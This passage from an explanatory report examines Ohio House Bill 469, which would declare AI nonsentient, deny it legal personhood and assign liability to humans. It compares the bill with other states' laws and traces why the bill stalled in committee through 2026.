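He was right that the capacity to feel is a poor test of who should make important decisions. But his change would not answer the critics' objection. Philosophers usually use "consciousness" to mean having subjective experience, and Alexander and Simon treat it as roughly interchangeable with sentience. In that sense, the bill would still declare something nobody knows to be true. It would also repeat itself, because the second division already denies that AI is conscious.

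The objection is stronger in Scott's narrower sense, because autonomy and reflective thought are at least partly visible in what a system does. An AI agent that plans a week of trades, checks its own reasoning and corrects a mistake shows something like both, even if it feels nothing. A statute declaring that no AI system could ever have these abilities would be easier to contradict than one about feelings. It would also fit poorly with the bill's purpose, since a rule that holds a human responsible is most useful when the machine acts by itself.

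Scott also expected AI companies to promote how conscious their products seem. The evidence so far is mixed. According to the law firm Akerman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that his company was "open to the idea" that its models could be conscious. He was admitting uncertainty more than promoting a product. Berg and Rosenblatt quote ChatGPT flatly denying that it is conscious.

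### Does human liability need the declaration?

The bill's liability rules do not depend on its declaration that AI is nonsentient. None of the liability sections in the Ohio General Assembly's text mentions sentience, and section 1357.08 separately provides that an AI system cannot bear liability. If legislators deleted the declaration, a client who lost $200,000 to a careless firm's trading agent would have the same claims against the same companies.

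A law can deny something personhood and make its owner liable for harm without declaring it nonsentient. Dogs, for example, can feel pain but are not legal persons, and Ohio holds their owners liable for bites in most cases without proof of carelessness.

Courts have also ruled that animals are not legal persons without denying that they have minds. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) recounts how the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. Its lawyers offered evidence that chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors, pursue goals and understand that others have minds. An appeals court ruled against the group because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

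A judge on the state's highest court nevertheless called the treatment of intelligent animals "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy". A supporter of HB 469 could take this as a warning that evidence of an inner life will tempt judges to extend rights to machines, which is probably the best practical argument for declaring AI nonsentient. But the bill also forbids "any form of legal personhood", which would prevent that whether or not AI can feel.

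John Ehrett opposes AI personhood, partly because he fears it would shield AI companies from liability. He would treat AI as a tool and apply product liability law. He suggests looking to cases about animals where courts see a system as more autonomous. Those cases hold people responsible for creatures that feel, so his approach does not require declaring AI nonsentient. John Crisp's testimony did not need the declaration either. The Blade reported that he called AI "not a moral actor", which is a point about responsibility rather than sentience.

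Arguments for AI personhood do not necessarily depend on consciousness either. Alexander and Caviola point out that corporations are not conscious but still own property and pay fines. An AI agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so a court might influence its behavior by threatening to take these away. Alexander and Caviola say this needs much more study.

The declaration's main distinctive effect would be on protections short of personhood, such as a law against mistreating AI systems. That gives people who care about AI welfare good reason to oppose it, while those who only want companies to pay for the harm their software causes have little reason to insist on it.

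### Idaho, Utah and Kentucky

Other states have pursued similar aims without declaring AI nonsentient. Rost counts Idaho's and Utah's laws among those that deny AI "consciousness, legal personhood, or moral status", but of the three, those two laws deal only with personhood.

| Measure | Stage | What it denies | Sentience or consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | Enacted 2022 | Personhood for AI, animals, environmental entities and inanimate objects | Not mentioned |
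| Utah law | Enacted 2024 | Government recognition of personhood for AI and ten other categories | Not mentioned |
| Ohio HB 469 | Introduced 2025 | Personhood for AI | Denies both |
| Kentucky proposal | Announced September 2026 | Personhood for AI, and its use as a shield from criminal liability | Not mentioned in news summaries |

Idaho's law is an especially useful comparison because it lists AI and animals together. Its legislators evidently thought they could deny that animals are persons without denying that animals feel. The law also predates ChatGPT, and Alexander and Caviola write that public debate at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights.

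*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. An early embryo has no nervous system to feel with, so these legislatures were not using sentience to decide who counts as a person.

The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to Rost. If a court found that legislators had intruded on judges' work by ruling out personhood, Ohio's instruction about what judges may consider conscious would presumably be at least as vulnerable.

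The Kentucky proposal comes closest to Claggett's stated aim. Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, wants to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the purpose as stopping people from escaping responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it. Claggett set out to abolish the same "it wasn't me, the AI did it" defense, but HB 469 mostly concerns lawsuits for damages, while Camuel's proposal concerns criminal charges.

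## Why the bill did not advance (November 2025 to December 2026)

HB 469 stalled in a House committee that its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs. As of November 22, 2026, the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* page still showed the bill in that committee, with the introduced text as the current version. Legislative leaders have explained why Ohio's AI bills in general moved slowly, but those comments were not about HB 469. The most likely reason it stalled is that Claggett either never produced the rewrite he had promised or could not win enough support for it.

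### The record after the third hearing

As of November 9, 2026, the committee's *Technology and Innovation* page on the Ohio House of Representatives' website still listed three hearings for the bill, the last on November 13, 2025, and no amendments. The committee does list amendments for other bills, including HB 185, which deals with deepfakes (realistic fake images and video). Claggett had told Evans of Ohio Capital Journal that he would tighten the definition of AI. He may have circulated a draft privately, but the committee apparently never took one up.

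Legislators sometimes revive a stalled bill by adding its text to another one. The General Assembly's page for HB 469 does not show that this happened. HB 469's text was not added to HB 392, the Right to Compute Act, which Claggett's committee approved in June 2026. The approved version would enact only section 9.89 of the Revised Code, while HB 469's provisions would go into chapter 1357.

A hearing or vote after November 22 is possible but would have been a sudden change after a year without any.

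### Claggett on federal preemption

When the committee broke for the winter, Claggett said it was reviewing about 15 AI-related measures and predicted that many would get out of committee, according to State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025). He said members had already amended most of the AI bills and would probably change them again when meetings resumed in February. HB 469 was evidently not among the amended bills, since the committee's list has no amendment to it.

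He was speaking in late November, when Republicans in the US House were considering adding a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defense bill. This would have been federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The US Senate had already removed a ten-year ban from a budget measure earlier in the year. Claggett was one of 280 state lawmakers who signed a letter to Congress opposing the new attempt.

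His own view was less absolute than the letter. He told State Affairs that he agreed in principle with President Trump about "having one system for the nation on some of the stuff", but he would not stand by and "allow Ohioans to be damaged by AI in criminals' hands". He wanted regulations that would prepare Ohio's courts for people using AI to do harm. He was talking about state AI laws in general, but this also fairly describes the purpose of HB 469's liability sections.

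### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules on December 11, 2025. It used three kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge burdensome state AI regulations, Axios (2025) reported.
- States with "onerous" AI laws could lose federal broadband money, according to Cardinal News.
- The order called for a legislative recommendation to Congress for a single federal framework.

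The Ohio legislature could still vote on a bill, but the order meant that the state might have to defend the resulting law in court or give up federal money.

The reaction in Ohio did not follow party lines. Senator Louis Blessing, a Republican, and Representative Christine Cockley, a Democrat, introduced matching resolutions against the federal effort (WDTN, *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution*, 2025). A spokesperson for the Senate's Republican majority said Blessing's resolution was his personal opinion. Justin Barnes of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, like the president, wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard", but he also thought states had a justifiable reason to protect their citizens.

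Trump's order does not explain the bill's slow start well. On December 16, five days after he signed the order, Axios named HB 469 among several Ohio AI bills that had not progressed significantly that year, though they may only have paused for the winter.

It could have mattered more in 2026. In February, Cliff Hayes, who chairs a technology committee in Virginia's House of Delegates, acknowledged the threat to the state's broadband money, which amounted to more than $800 million. "We've heard the alarm," he said, according to Cardinal News. Claggett did not acknowledge such a threat in his published remarks, and he had signed the letter on the other side. Still, a chair has less reason to push a bill through committee if the leaders of his chamber doubt that the state could enforce it.

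Federal officials might have called HB 469's liability rules onerous, because they could impose real costs on AI companies. The ban on marrying a chatbot would probably not burden any business. If the order was the main obstacle, Claggett could have cut the bill down to its provisions on marriage and personhood and advanced those.

### What the committee did instead

The committee went back to work on February 3, 2026. Its agenda, on the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation Committee Meeting* (2026) page, included the minutes of November 13, so this was apparently its first meeting since HB 469's last hearing. Over the next four months it heard at least six other bills related to AI or advanced computing:

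| Date (2026) | Bill | Committee action |
|---|---|---|
| February 3 | HB 392 | Fourth hearing |
| February 17 | HB 524 | Third hearing |
| February 24, March 3 | HB 650 | First and second hearings |
| March 3, 11 and 17 | HB 628 | First, second and third hearings |
| June 2 | HB 185 | Fifth hearing |
| June 2 | Senate Bill 163 | First hearing in the House |
| June 9 | HB 392 | Fifth hearing |

HB 392 is the most useful comparison because it and HB 469 both had their third hearing on November 13, 2025. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University testified on both bills. HB 392 then had two more hearings, and the committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

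The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392* would make it harder for state agencies and local governments to restrict the use of computing resources, including AI. It relies on the idea of a "compelling governmental interest", which it defines as an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public". It would also require risk management policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

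HB 392 had the organized support that HB 469 lacked. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page lists the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, the Buckeye Institute, the Abundance Institute and Americans for Prosperity among the proponents at its second hearing. In February, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also supported the bill. In *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, Thierer (2026) argued that Europe had smothered its digital entrepreneurs with "red tape and liability threats" and that Ohio could set a better example. He did not mention HB 469, but making owners responsible for any direct or indirect harm from their AI, as that bill does, is close to what he was warning against.

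The legislature could pass both bills without contradiction, since HB 392 limits what governments may restrict and HB 469 is mostly about who pays for damage. But the bills differ politically, and HB 392, which business groups wanted, advanced further. The full House had still not passed it by August 2026, according to House records.

HB 650, which would set up a commission on frontier technologies and quantum computing, moved faster. Its sponsor, Heidi Workman, is the vice chair of Claggett's committee. After two House hearings, the bill was before a Senate committee on April 14, so the House must have passed it within about six weeks. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 650* page lists 32 cosponsors, including Claggett and the House Democratic leader, Dani Isaacsohn. The bill was presumably easier to support because a commission that studies technology creates no new liability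 for anyone.

HB 469 has no cosponsors, which is a sign of weak support. The lack of cosponsors can't fully explain why the bill did not advance, because HB 392 got out of committee with two sponsors and one cosponsor.

The outside groups that had supported HB 469 also returned to the committee to support other bills. John Crisp of Falcon Forge AI testified for HB 650 in February. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI testified in March for HB 628, a bill from Representative Ty Mathews. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page also lists the Chamber of Commerce and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, as proponents. Crisp and Parikh may not have given up on HB 469, but it had no further hearings.

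So the committee had time for AI bills and was willing to hear them, including some that would penalize companies. HB 524, for example, would let the state seek up to $50,000 per violation from developers whose models encourage self-harm or violence. As chair, Claggett could have scheduled a fourth hearing for his own bill at any of these meetings. It is unclear from the public record why he didn't. He may have lacked the votes, been waiting for an unfinished redraft, or decided to put other bills first. The unfinished redraft has the most direct evidence, since he announced amendments and none appeared.

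### The explanations from legislative leaders

In May 2026, the statehouse reporter Morgan Trau asked Ohio's legislative leaders why AI bills had not moved. Her article, which WCPO published, covered bills on deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. HB 469 was not among them, so the leaders' answers are only indirect evidence of why it did not advance.

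House Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican, gave two reasons. The first was that the technology is confusing, and legislators struggle to work out what they can usefully do about it. This fits HB 469 reasonably well, since witnesses had found its definition of AI too broad and a better one is hard to write.

Huffman's second reason was legal. He said a state regulation of AI is "not just going to be within the state of Ohio" and pointed to the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts also use the clause to strike down state laws that burden that trade too heavily. Huffman thought federal power had "far overreached", but he saw the clause as an obstacle to state regulation.

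This objection is a real obstacle for some AI laws. By May, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were in a legal fight with Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination, WCPO reported. The objection is weaker against HB 469. States routinely apply their own injury law to products from elsewhere, so an Ohioan hurt by a defective car from Michigan can sue under Ohio law. A rule about who pays when AI harms someone in Ohio would usually work the same way. The Commerce Clause has even less to do with the bill's rules on who can marry or serve as a company director.

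Senate President Rob McColley, also a Republican, said he supported some AI rules, particularly against pornographic material, but that the committee process had to play out. "I'm sure they have their reasons for taking time on these bills," he told Trau. That answer left the question to committee chairs, and the chair of HB 469's committee was Claggett, the bill's sponsor.

The Democratic leaders disagreed somewhat on how fast to act. Nickie Antonio, the party's Senate leader, warned against "knee-jerk responses" and wanted more study first. Isaacsohn said the federal government should regulate AI but would do nothing useful, so Ohio had to act.

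The delay of Senate Bill 163 suggests another reason HB 469 would have struggled. SB 163 would outlaw AI-generated child sexual abuse material and require watermarks on AI products. Prosecutors and the attorney general backed it, and nobody publicly opposed the idea, but it sat in a Senate committee for nearly a year. Mahoning Matters reported that the sticking point was a private right of action, which would let individuals sue. If that was enough to delay a bill with so much support, HB 469, which is largely about who can be sued, would probably have had a harder time. The Senate eventually sent SB 163 to the House, where Claggett's committee held the bill's first hearing on June 2.

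### The end of the session

By November 2026, reporters expected most of the remaining AI bills to fail. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) described lawmakers from both parties trying to pass something before their December deadline. Three days later, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026) cited an Ohio Capital Journal count of eight AI-related bills in Claggett's committee. HB 469 was probably one of them, because official records from that month list it there. The count was lower than the roughly 15 Claggett had given a year earlier, partly because HB 392 had left the committee.

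*What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that Republican leaders were hurrying in the final weeks to pass bills before Amy Acton, a Democrat, becomes governor in January. Their main priorities were bills on abortion, guns, diversity programs in public schools, and data centers. The article does not mention HB 469.

The bill remains pending until the 136th General Assembly ends. To become law, it would have to clear every remaining step in both chambers in the last weeks of the session and avoid a veto. Adding its text to a bill already close to passage would be quicker, but the Ohio constitution limits each bill to one subject, so the two would have to share a subject.

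If none of that happens, HB 469 lapses. Any member of the next legislature could introduce a new version, but it would need its own number, committee referral and first hearing. In his November 2025 interviews with Ohio Capital Journal and State Affairs, Claggett talked about amending bills and getting them out of committee but did not mention trying again in a later session. If he serves in the next House and reintroduces the bill, he would control its schedule again only if the Speaker reappointed him as committee chair.
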